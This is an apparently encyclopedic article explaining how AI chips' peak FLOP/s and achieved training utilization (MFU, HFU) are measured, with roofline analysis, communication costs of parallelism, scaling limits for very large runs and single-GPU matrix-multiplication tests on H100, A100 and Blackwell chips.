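# Peak chip throughput and achieved utilization in AI training

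## What peak throughput and utilization measure

An AI chip's peak throughput is the most arithmetic it could do in one second, as listed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Utilization is the share of that peak that a program achieves in practice. When companies train large AI models, the share is often less than half. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 language models on about 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a utilization of 41% at that scale, after careful tuning of hardware and software. NVIDIA rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used, so each chip did roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second.

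Training time is inversely proportional to utilization. A job of fixed size takes about 2.4 times as long at 41% utilization as it would at the peak rate, and a customer who rents the chips by the hour pays about 2.4 times as much. However, the utilization figure depends on how one counts the arithmetic the model needs and which of several possible peaks one divides by. Two engineers with the same logs can therefore arrive at figures that differ by a factor of two or more.

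### How manufacturers arrive at a peak

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of them per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. Nearly all the FLOP in a modern AI model belong to matrix multiplications, for which NVIDIA's chips have dedicated circuits, the Tensor Cores. An H100 contains 132 processors (NVIDIA's term is streaming multiprocessors), each with Tensor Cores of its own. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from NVIDIA, compute the peak from three quantities:

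Peak FLOP/s = processors × FLOP per processor per clock cycle × maximum clock frequency

For the H100 in BF16: 132 × 4,096 × 1,830 MHz = 989 TFLOP/s

The 4,096 is the number of 16-bit operations that the Tensor Cores of one processor complete per clock cycle. The general-purpose arithmetic units beside them complete 256 operations per cycle, at 32 bits. The 1,830 MHz is the highest frequency at which the Tensor Cores run in BF16. The rest of the processor can run at up to 1,980 MHz, and using that figure by mistake gives 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is about 8% too high.

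Peak throughput is a product of design constants, so it can be calculated without running a program. A chip reaches it only if every Tensor Core works in every cycle at the top frequency. The same formula gives 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16 for each GPU in NVIDIA's later GB200 (148 processors × 8,192 FLOP per cycle × 2,062 MHz). Most of the 2.5-fold increase over the H100 comes from the doubling of FLOP per cycle, and the rest comes from 12% more processors and a 13% faster clock.

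The peak also depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and NVIDIA's NVFP4 in 4, with less precision each time. Halving the bits roughly doubles the stated peak, so an H100 with 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 has about 1,979 in FP8. Figures "with sparsity" are twice as high for the same format because they assume matrices with half their entries zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them.

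Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which have no such pattern, so the sparse figures on a specification sheet can mislead. When NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100, it listed preliminary BF16 peaks of both 1,000 TFLOP/s for dense matrices and 2,000 for sparse ones. Its current product page lists the sparse figures, 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, and marks them as sparse only with an asterisk. A reader who mistook 1,979 for the dense peak would calculate Meta's utilization as about 20% instead of 41%. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, tells its customers to divide by the dense figure, as is done for published MFU numbers.

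### How much arithmetic a model needs

To train a language model, a computer feeds it text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each batch of tokens requires a forward pass, in which the model predicts each next token, and a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error. Together, the two passes take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this rule.

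Most parameters are weights in matrices. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each weight by one number from the layer's input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. At each layer, the backward pass calculates the gradient (the rate of change of the error) with respect to the weights, which is needed to update them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer before. Each gradient takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight. The total is 6 FLOP per weight for each token, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for generating code, derives it in the same way. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes 420 billion FLOP per token.

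The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The comparison itself involves no weights, and the FLOP it takes per token grow with the length of the text. *CWM* gives this as 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is the sequence length, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. According to *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for the training library MaxText, attention generally accounts for around 10% of the FLOP at a sequence length of 8,000 tokens and may account for around 90% at 128,000.

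Utilization figures differ in how they count the computation for attention. Each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so half of the possible pairs of tokens need no computation. MaxText used to count that half and has since stopped, but other software still includes it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts all the pairs for a model of 8 billion parameters with sequences of 8,192 tokens, which gives 57.9 billion FLOP per token, including 12.9 billion for attention. Leaving out the unneeded half would give 51.5 billion, and the simpler rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, which ignores attention between tokens, gives 48.2 billion. A run with 40% utilization by the first count would have 36% by the second and 33% by the third, at the same speed on the same chips.

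A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and FLOP estimates usually count only those. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model that has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for each token. By the 6-FLOP rule, each token therefore requires about 140 billion FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give about 3 trillion.

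Training software sometimes miscounts a model's operations. Pedersen and colleagues examined a mixture-of-experts job on 288 H100s whose software reported 54% of the 989 TFLOP/s BF16 peak. The software calculated this as if the experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed these to 512. After the team corrected the formula, the figure fell to 18%.

### MFU and HFU

Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues at Google introduced model FLOP utilization (MFU) in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. They defined it in terms of speed. The numerator is the number of tokens per second that a system processes. The denominator is the number it would process at peak FLOP/s if it did only the operations that the forward and backward passes require. No manufacturer publishes a maximum number of tokens per second, but, as NVIDIA (2026) points out in a guide to these measures,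 one can get it by dividing the chips' combined peak by the FLOP per token. The definition then becomes:

MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Most earlier reports had used a different ratio, which the PaLM paper calls hardware FLOP utilization (HFU). It has the same denominator, but its numerator includes every operation that the chips execute. The two ratios differ mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and for a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. Engineers therefore commonly discard most of them and have the chips recompute them when the backward pass reaches them. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the chips perform 8 FLOP where the model requires 6.

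Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), also from NVIDIA, made the distinction more precise in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. They define model FLOP as the operations required for a single forward and backward pass, regardless of implementation or hardware limits, and hardware FLOP as the operations the chips actually perform in that iteration. Dividing these counts by the iteration time and then by peak throughput gives MFU and HFU, respectively.

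The PaLM paper argues for MFU over HFU because HFU can rise without any gain in speed. Recomputation raises HFU by keeping the Tensor Cores busy, but the model processes no additional text. MaxText adds that hardware FLOP also include incidental work, such as rearranging data, that is specific to the program rather than the model. MFU avoids this problem because, for a given model, chip and number of chips, a run with twice the MFU processes exactly twice as many tokens per second.

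An experiment by Korthikanti and colleagues shows how much the choice between MFU and HFU can matter. They trained a model of 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s, the generation before the H100, with a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. With full recomputation, the MFU was 42.1%. They then saved memory by splitting among several chips some activations that each chip would otherwise have stored in full. This let them recompute only a part of the attention step that takes much memory but little arithmetic. MFU rose by 12.1 percentage points to 54.2%, and training ran 29% faster. HFU would not have shown the improvement. Full recomputation performs 8 FLOP for every 6 the model requires, so the slower run had an HFU of about 56%. The faster run, with less than 2% extra operations, had an HFU of about 55%.

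The same ratio allows a rough conversion of older figures. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*, which compares training on the company's chips with published results from other systems, multiplies one set of numbers that included recomputation by 0.75, or 6/8, to make them comparable with MFU. The conversion is valid only for full recomputation, so it would have reduced the figure for the fast run above by far too much.

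Both ratios normally count only matrix multiplications. Other steps, such as normalizing a layer's output, contribute very few FLOP but still take time. NVIDIA cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the FLOP but only 61% of the runtime. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a low MFU whether the time went to these other steps, communication between chips or idleness.

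### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a dense model of 70 billion parameters (one that uses all of them for every token) in BF16 on 1,024 H100s, and measures a throughput of 960,000 tokens per second. The model requires 6 × 70 billion × 960,000 FLOP/s, or about 403,000 TFLOP/s. The combined peak of the chips is 1,024 × 989, or about 1,013,000 TFLOP/s. Dividing the required throughput by the peak gives an MFU of 39.8%. At peak, the same cluster would process 2.4 million tokens per second and finish training on a trillion tokens in just under five days instead of twelve.

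If the company uses full recomputation, the chips execute 8 × 70 billion × 960,000 FLOP/s, or about 538,000 TFLOP/s, and the HFU is 53.1%. The training speed is still 960,000 tokens per second. The table also shows utilization calculated with a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which is both the H100's sparse peak in BF16 and its dense peak in FP8.

| Ratio, at 960,000 tokens per second | FLOP per parameter per token | Assumed peak per H100 | Result |
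|---|---|---|---|
| MFU, dense BF16 peak | 6 | 989 TFLOP/s | 39.8% |
| HFU with full recomputation, dense BF16 peak | 8 | 989 TFLOP/s | 53.1% |
| MFU, sparse BF16 or dense FP8 peak | 6 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 19.9% |

Using the sparse peak as the denominator for a BF16 run is a mistake. For runs that use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, more than one denominator is reasonable. One option is to use the BF16 peak for every format. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does this for 8-bit runs on NVIDIA's B300, with an assumed BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per GPU, and notes that the results are not utilization of the FP8 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does the same for 4-bit runs, with an assumed BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. Utilization calculated this way can exceed 100%. It is a sound measure of training speed, but it does not show how much of the 4-bit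 capacity the run used.

The other option is to calculate a peak for the mixture of formats. Pedersen and colleagues divide a run's total FLOP by the time the run would take if each format ran at its own peak. With half of the FLOP in BF16 at 2,500 TFLOP/s and half in FP8 at 5,000, the effective peak is 3,333 TFLOP/s. This is below the simple average of 3,750 because the BF16 half takes two thirds of the time.

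### Why monitoring tools show a different number

GPU monitoring dashboards usually include a percentage labeled "GPU utilization". It can be near 100% during a run whose MFU is 20%, and both numbers can be correct. According to CoreWeave documentation from September 2026, NVIDIA's monitoring software reports the fraction of time that at least one kernel, meaning a program on the GPU, is running. The amount of work the kernel does has no effect on the reading. A kernel that kept only one of an H100's 132 processors busy would produce a reading of 100%, although it could reach at most 0.8% of the chip's peak throughput.

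High activity readings with low MFU are normal in jobs that spend much of their time moving data, because the kernels that move data also count as activity. For training, CoreWeave recommends a separate counter that records the share of time the Tensor Cores are active. CoreWeave treats this share as an upper limit on MFU, and hardware-counter estimates of utilization also start from it.

### Splitting the work across chips

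Large models do not fit on one GPU. Korthikanti and colleagues calculate that training even a 22-billion-parameter model takes more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an A100, counting activations and the data that the training program stores for each parameter. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the copies combine their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips compute parts of the same multiplication and exchange the partial results. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, and the chips pass activations forward and gradients backward.

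All three methods require chips to exchange data, and the chips lose time whenever they wait for it. Tensor parallelism communicates the most, so engineers usually confine it to a small group of GPUs with fast links between them. Large runs combine the methods. For their 530-billion-parameter model, Korthikanti and colleagues split every layer across 8 GPUs and arranged the layers in 35 pipeline stages, so each copy of the model used 280 GPUs. Eight data-parallel copies brought the total to 2,240. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's use of a fourth method, context parallelism, which divides long sequences of text among chips.

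## Theory: why chips wait for data

A chip can wait for data even when it works alone. The Tensor Cores take their inputs from memories on the processor that are too small to hold a large model. The parameters and activations are stored in a separate high-bandwidth memory (80 gigabytes on an H100), and the chip has to load them before it can multiply them. If loading takes longer than multiplying, the Tensor Cores are idle for the difference.

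### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into an upper bound on speed that fits on one line. It uses two properties of the chip, its peak FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can move to or from memory per second). The third input is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves:

Attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

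An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). A program that performs 100 FLOP per byte can run at no more than 335 TFLOP/s on it, or 34% of the 989 TFLOP/s BF16 peak, because the memory can't supply data any faster. At 500 FLOP per byte, the memory could support 1,675 TFLOP/s, so the peak becomes the limit. The limit switches from memory bandwidth to peak throughput at 989 ÷ 3.35, or 295 FLOP per byte, which the paper calls the ridge point. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes up to the ridge point and then stays flat, like a roof.

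The paper compares two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak throughput but the same memory bandwidth, because AMD built both for the same socket. The ridge point therefore rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte could run no faster on the X4 than on the X2, and could use less than a quarter of the X4's peak throughput.

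The bound assumes that the chip loads the next data while it works on the current data. If the two steps take turns, their times add up, and a program at the ridge point gets only half the peak. A program can also fall far below the roof for reasons unrelated to memory. Williams and colleagues draw lower ceilings for programs that lack particular optimizations. On the X2 system, the ceiling dropped from a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s to 8.8 billion for a program with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications, and to 2.2 billion if the program also failed to keep several operations in progress at once.

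### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MKN FLOP, since each of the M × N results needs K multiplications and K additions. At best, the chip reads each input once and writes the result once. That is MK + KN + MN numbers, at 2 bytes each in BF16, so:

Arithmetic intensity = 2MKN ÷ 2(MK + KN + MN) = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

For square matrices with n rows and columns, the intensity is n/3. An H100 needs 295 FLOP per byte, so the matrices must have at least about 886 rows and columns. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives almost the same size, 896, for 8-bit numbers and a slightly rounded peak. The number format makes no difference because halving the bits doubles both the intensity and the peak.

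The intensity is always lower than the smallest of the three dimensions. In training, one dimension is usually the number of tokens the chip processes together, and the other two belong to the weight matrix. With 128 tokens and a weight matrix of 8,192 × 8,192, the intensity is 124 FLOP per byte, and an H100 can reach at most 42% of its BF16 peak. The multiplication reaches the ridge point at about 318 tokens.

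Large training runs normally stay well above this threshold. For Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each A100 multiplied matrices with dimensions of 12,288, 6,144 and 2,048. The formula gives an intensity of about 1,365 FLOP per byte, nine times what an A100 needs.

The steps between the matrix multiplications do much less arithmetic per byte moved. Adding two lists of BF16 numbers takes one addition for every 6 bytes moved, so an H100 can reach at most about 0.6 TFLOP/s, less than 0.1% of its peak. This is why such steps took up so much of BERT's runtime. Programmers reduce this time by fusing such a step with the multiplication before it, so that the intermediate result doesn't have to be written to memory and read back.

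### How the ratios changed from V100 to Blackwell

The ridge point applies to any link that brings data to the chip. Besides memory, a GPU in a large cluster depends on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between nearby GPUs, and on a slower network between servers, usually InfiniBand. The table shows each chip's dense 16-bit peak divided by the bandwidth of each link. A higher ratio means a program has to do more arithmetic per byte to keep the chip busy.

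| GPU | Peak, TFLOP/s | FLOP per byte of memory traffic | FLOP per byte over NVLink | FLOP per byte between servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (FP16) | 125 | 139 (900 GB/s) | 833 (150 GB/s) | 20,000 (6.25 GB/s) |
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 153 (2,039 GB/s) | 1,040 (300 GB/s) | 12,480 (25 GB/s) |
| H100 | 989 | 295 (3,350 GB/s) | 2,198 (450 GB/s) | 19,780 (50 GB/s) |
| B200 | 2,250 | 281 (8,000 GB/s) | 2,500 (900 GB/s) | 45,000 (50 GB/s) |
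| GB200 | 2,500 | 313 (8,000 GB/s) | 2,778 (900 GB/s) | 50,000 (50 GB/s) |

The V100 row uses FP16, another 16-bit format, because the chip's Tensor Cores do not support BF16 (NVIDIA, 2021). The V100 and A100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheets (NVIDIA, 2019; NVIDIA, 2021). NVIDIA gives the H100's peak with sparsity, so the table shows half that figure. The B200 figures combine data from NVIDIA's pages on its HGX boards and the DGX B200 server. The GB200 figures are NVIDIA's totals for a 72-GPU rack divided by 72.

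The network column assumes one InfiniBand adapter per GPU from the A100 onward. The adapter's speed is 200 gigabits per second in the DGX A100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2020) and 400 in NVIDIA's description of the DGX GB200. The V100 figure is one eighth of the per-server bandwidth that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list. Both network columns count one direction only. NVIDIA's advertised NVLink bandwidth is the sum of both directions, so the H100's 900 GB/s is 450 GB/s each way (Lockwood).

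The H100 brought the largest across-the-board deterioration in the balance between compute and bandwidth. Its peak throughput is 3.2 times that of the A100, but its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 times as high and its NVLink bandwidth 1.5 times. The ratio of peak throughput to memory bandwidth therefore rose by 93%, and the ratio to NVLink bandwidth by 111%. In the multiplication with 128 tokens, an A100 could reach up to 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of its peak, and an H100 up to 416 TFLOP/s, or 42%. The H100 is 1.6 times as fast on this task, but its utilization is 39 percentage points lower. Work with large matrices would not lose utilization in this way, although experiments have also measured lower training utilization on the H100 than on the A100.

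The trend largely stopped inside the server with Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and GB200. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's peak throughput, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and twice its NVLink bandwidth. The ratio of peak throughput to memory bandwidth has therefore stayed close to 300 since the H100, while the ratio of peak throughput to NVLink bandwidth rose by 14% for the B200 and 26% for the GB200.

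Between servers, the ratio fell by 38% from the V100 to the A100, because NVIDIA quadrupled the network bandwidth per GPU. It then rose to 45,000 with the B200, which has the same 400-gigabit adapters as the H100. NVIDIA doubled the network bandwidth for the next chip, the B300, which lowers the ratio to 22,500, close to that of the H100. The GB200 sends less of its traffic over the slower network between servers because NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in its rack, compared with 8 in an H100 or B200 server.

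### The cost of splitting the work

Data-parallel copies of a model combine their gradients after every batch in an operation called an all-reduce. Each GPU receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds (exactly 2(N − 1)/N for N copies), one while the GPUs compute the sums and one when they share the results. In a 16-bit format, that is 4 bytes per parameter. The computation takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a copy that processes t tokens per batch does 6t FLOP for every 4 bytes received, an intensity of 1.5t FLOP per byte.

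The size of the model cancels out, leaving a minimum number of tokens per copy. The table's last column gives this minimum, which is about 8,300 on A100s, 13,200 on H100s and 30,000 on B200s. The minimum is higher for mixture-of-experts models because the copies exchange gradients for all the parameters, including those that a given token does not use. For Reflection's Beam model, which uses about one parameter in 21 for each token, it would be about 21 times as high.

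In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, if each copy of the model occupies one server of eight GPUs and a batch has 4 million tokens, each of the 128 copies gets 31,250 tokens. At the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s per chip, the computation would take 1.66 seconds per batch, and the all-reduce takes 0.69 seconds. The all-reduce adds no time if it runs entirely alongside the computation, but if none of it overlaps, MFU cannot exceed about 70%.

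Now suppose the company uses 8,192 GPUs for the same batch, a case of strong scaling. The computation shrinks to 0.21 seconds, but each GPU still needs 0.70 seconds to receive the same gradients, so MFU cannot exceed 30% even with perfect overlap. The company could enlarge the batch instead, but the benefit is limited. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and beyond a size called the critical batch size, more tokens barely improve the estimate.

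Tensor parallelism requires an exchange in every layer rather than once per batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyze a simplified block of two weight matrices. The first expands each token's vector to a larger inner width f, and the second shrinks it back. If k GPUs split the block along f, each does a kth of the arithmetic, but the data it receives per token hardly changes with k. The intensity is 1.5f ÷ (k − 1) FLOP per byte. For Falcon-180B, which had an inner width of 49,152, splitting the block across eight GPUs gives about 10,500, almost five times what an H100 needs over NVLink. If each GPU were in a different server, the network would limit H100s to 53% of their BF16 peak and B200s to 23%. Very large clusters can split the matrices along both dimensions. The data per GPU then falls with the square root of k, but still more slowly than the arithmetic does.

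Pipeline parallelism moves little data, but it leaves GPUs idle at the start and end of each batch. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of work has passed through all the others, and in the backward pass the first stage waits in the same way. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the last stage waits for p − 1 steps and then works for m:

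Idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

For 16 stages and 64 microbatches, this is 15/79, or 19%. With only 16 microbatches it would be 48%.

Two refinements reduce the loss. In interleaving, each GPU holds several separate groups of layers, and every microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. Four groups per GPU would cut the loss from 19% to 5.5%, but require about four times as much pipeline communication. A later schedule called ZB-H2 fills the idle time with gradient calculations that no other stage needs. It removes all the idle time if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches, but uses about twice as much memory as interleaving.

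Using more microbatches also makes each one smaller. If a copy of the model receives 31,250 tokens per batch and divides them into 64 microbatches, each has 488 tokens. An H100 needs 318 to avoid waiting on memory with an 8,192-wide weight matrix, and tensor parallelism raises that minimum by making the matrices narrower. Choosing how to split a training run therefore means trading off idle stages, network traffic and memory traffic.

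### Limits for very large runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these costs in a model of how far training can grow before utilization falls. Their program tries every way of dividing a run among a given number of GPUs, picks the fastest, and looks for the smallest cluster that finishes in three months. They also derived approximate formulas by hand for a batch of 4 million tokens and a network of 100 two-matrix blocks.

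If a dense model with N parameters is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 120N² FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The ratio of 20 comes from the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, which estimates how best to divide computation between model size and data. A larger model has larger matrices, which more GPUs can share, so the number of GPUs that can work efficiently grows in proportion to N, as does the amount of work they can finish in three months. But the work required grows with N², so beyond some model size, finishing in three months would take more GPUs than can work efficiently.

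Bandwidth limits how thinly the work can be divided. For a server of eight H100s, each piece of a weight matrix must be at least 26,400 numbers wide and high, or the network takes longer than the arithmetic. The server must also process at least 591 tokens at a time, or memory becomes the bottleneck. With these minimums, the largest dense training run at good utilization is about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, which would train a model of 12 trillion parameters on 2.4 million H100s.

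Latency, the delay before any transfer or calculation starts, sets a second limit. The researchers found that an A100 took at least 4.5 microseconds to do a matrix multiplication, however small. They allow 9 microseconds to include the network delay. Each batch requires 400 multiplications in sequence, two per block in each direction, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such batches fit in three months, for a total of 8.6×10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of about 430 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2×10³¹ FLOP, and adding GPUs would not make a larger run possible in that time. Losses from latency begin with runs about a ninth of that size.

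The simulation gives similar results to the formulas. It lets batch size and depth grow slowly with the size of the run and lowers the chips' clock speeds to what they sustain under load. The thresholds are where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| GPU, 16-bit | Smallest efficient piece of a weight matrix, per server | Bandwidth limit from the formula | Simulated threshold, dense | Simulated threshold, mixture-of-experts |
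|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 26,700 × 26,700 | 1×10²⁷ FLOP | 3×10²⁷ FLOP | 2×10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 16,700 × 16,700 | 3×10²⁸ FLOP | 3×10²⁸ FLOP | 2×10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 | 26,400 × 26,400 | 2×10²⁸ FLOP | 2×10²⁸ FLOP | 7×10²⁸ FLOP |

The H100 is faster than the A100 but has a lower threshold. Its ratio of arithmetic to network bandwidth is 58% higher, so it needs pieces 58% wider and taller, and fewer GPUs can share a model. The drop in the number of GPUs slightly outweighs the gain in speed per chip.

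Beyond the threshold, adding GPUs can still speed up a run, but each GPU contributes less. In the bandwidth-limited range, the researchers expect utilization to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the cluster would make training 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. Once latency is the limit, doubling the cluster doesn't make training any faster.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the thresholds are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. The bandwidth formula depends on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so doubling the batch size allows a run four times as large. It also depends on the fourth power of the minimum width of a matrix piece, which in turn depends on network bandwidth. The biggest open question is how fast the critical batch size grows as models improve. The baseline estimate assumes that it grows as the sixth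 root of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has reported growth closer to the cube root, and under that assumption the simulated H100 threshold rises from 2×10²⁸ to 3×10³³ FLOP.

Better hardware would help more if several parts of it improved together. In the simulation, cutting all latencies to a tenth raises the dense H100 threshold to 1×10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting every GPU at NVLink speed raises it to 4×10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5×10³¹. However, funding may limit training runs before hardware does, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per H100-hour.

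The paper predates large Blackwell clusters, but its bandwidth formula needs only a few specifications, so it can be applied to them. For B200 servers with 400-gigabit adapters, it gives a limit of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth of the H100 figure. That limit corresponds to some 230,000 GPUs. Doubling the network bandwidth, as in the B300, multiplies the limit by 16, to about 6×10²⁸, if memory bandwidth stays the same. Treating a GB200 rack as a single server with 72 GPUs gives about 2×10²⁹. These figures are at least as uncertain as the original, but the network around a Blackwell GPU seems to matter more to the limit than the GPU itself.

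### How close current runs are

In late 2024, 10²⁸ FLOP was about a hundred times the largest training run to date, and training compute was growing 4.2-fold per year. Projecting that trend forward two years puts the largest runs of late 2026 at about 2×10²⁷ FLOP. If the projection is right, these runs are about a factor of ten below the H100 threshold but only a factor of two below the threshold for B200s with 400-gigabit adapters, a difference well within the margin of error.

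Most of the present gap between peak and achieved throughput must come from effects that the model leaves out or makes generous assumptions about. Meta achieved 41% of the H100's dense BF16 peak when training Llama 3 on fewer than a hundredth of the 2.4 million GPUs at which the bandwidth limit applies. Controlled experiments have also measured losses in much smaller clusters.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real utilization to be lower than their results because their model makes many simplifying assumptions. They assume that GPUs never fail or slow down, and they rule out recomputation, arguing that very large clusters have memory to spare. They neglect the extra data movement in attention, assume that the small steps between multiplications take no time, and assume that a mixture-of-experts model always divides its tokens evenly among the experts. In their model, nearly all communication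 can run alongside computation, except for data-parallel transfers and the filling and emptying of the pipeline. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the model smaller for the same amount of computation and leaves less work to divide among the GPUs at each step.

Later models have dealt with such effects mainly by measuring them. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a tool that covers 22 kinds of constraint, from memory bandwidth to the cost of capital. Its formula for an all-reduce adds a delay for each of 2(N − 1) messages to the transfer time. For the 128 copies in the example above, this would come to about 1.3 milliseconds at 5 microseconds per message. The tool reproduces published results to within 7%, but it accounts for software overhead and slow machines with a single efficiency coefficient, so utilization is partly an input that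 the user has to supply. According to the same paper, a more specialized tool called Lumos predicts training speed on up to 512 H100s with an average error of 3.3%, but it needs timings of the individual kernels, recorded on the real hardware.

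## Tests on single chips: how close one matrix multiplication comes to peak

A large matrix multiplication on a single GPU uses no network and rarely waits for memory, and its useful operations are easy to count (2MNK for an M×K matrix times a K×N matrix). The remaining gap between measured and peak throughput comes from the chip and the software library that drives it. In published tests, an H100 reached 73% to 80% of its 989 TFLOP/s dense BF16 peak.

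Pedersen and colleagues measured where the rest goes. They took 500 random matrix shapes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format: FP16, FP8 and TF32 on the H100 and GB200, and NVFP4 on the GB200 only. TF32 is NVIDIA's reduced-precision format for 32-bit data, with half the peak of BF16. Each multiplication ran repeatedly for five minutes while counters on the chip recorded its clock frequency and the share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores were active. A separate pass counted the operations that the chip executed, which can exceed the 2MNK that the result requires. These measurements combine as follows:

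Share of peak = active share of cycles × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock) × (useful operations ÷ executed operations)

Without the last term, the formula gives the hardware-counter utilization, which the NVIDIA team calls Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). OFU was usually 1 to 2 percentage points too high. With the last term, the average error was 0.06 points for FP16 on the H100 and no more than 1.2 points for any combination, so the three terms account for nearly the whole gap.

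Most of the shortfall from peak throughput comes from a lower clock speed, and inactive cycles account for only a small part. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best libraries keep the Tensor Cores busy for about 95% of cycles in large multiplications.

### Power limits and the clock

Pedersen and colleagues ran continuous BF16 multiplications of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices on an H100 and measured its clock frequency a thousand times per second. The frequency averaged 1,352 MHz and ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, while the chip's peak throughput is calculated at 1,830 MHz. At the average frequency, an H100 can do at most 731 TFLOP/s, or 74% of its peak, even if every Tensor Core works in every cycle.

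The chip slows down to stay within its power limit, which is 700 watts for a standard H100. Transistors use energy each time they switch, so power rises with the clock frequency and with the number of transistors that switch per cycle. A faster clock also needs a higher voltage, and the energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage. When a program would exceed the limit, the chip's firmware lowers the frequency and voltage enough to stay within it. Poor cooling can force the clock down further.

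When power limits a chip's speed, the speed of a matrix multiplication depends on the values in the matrices, because they affect how many transistors switch. Horace He (2024), in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, timed multiplications of 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on an A100 limited to 330 watts instead of the usual 400. The chip reached 257 TFLOP/s with random numbers, or 82% of its 312 TFLOP/s 16-bit peak, and 295 TFLOP/s with all zeros, or 95%. It performs the same operations in the same order in both cases, but zeros make fewer transistors switch. The difference disappeared when Horace He capped the clock low enough that power was no longer the constraint. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, also found that changing only the input data noticeably changes a multiplication's power consumption.

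The choice of input data can therefore distort a benchmark. Horace He noticed the effect when a profiling tool that filled its matrices with integers reported 288 TFLOP/s for a program that reached 257 TFLOP/s on random data. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a benchmark that solves systems of equations scales its inputs down so far that almost all fall below FP16's normal range. AMD's MI250X rounds such numbers to zero, so the benchmark's main step multiplied only zeros, but the run still passed its accuracy check.

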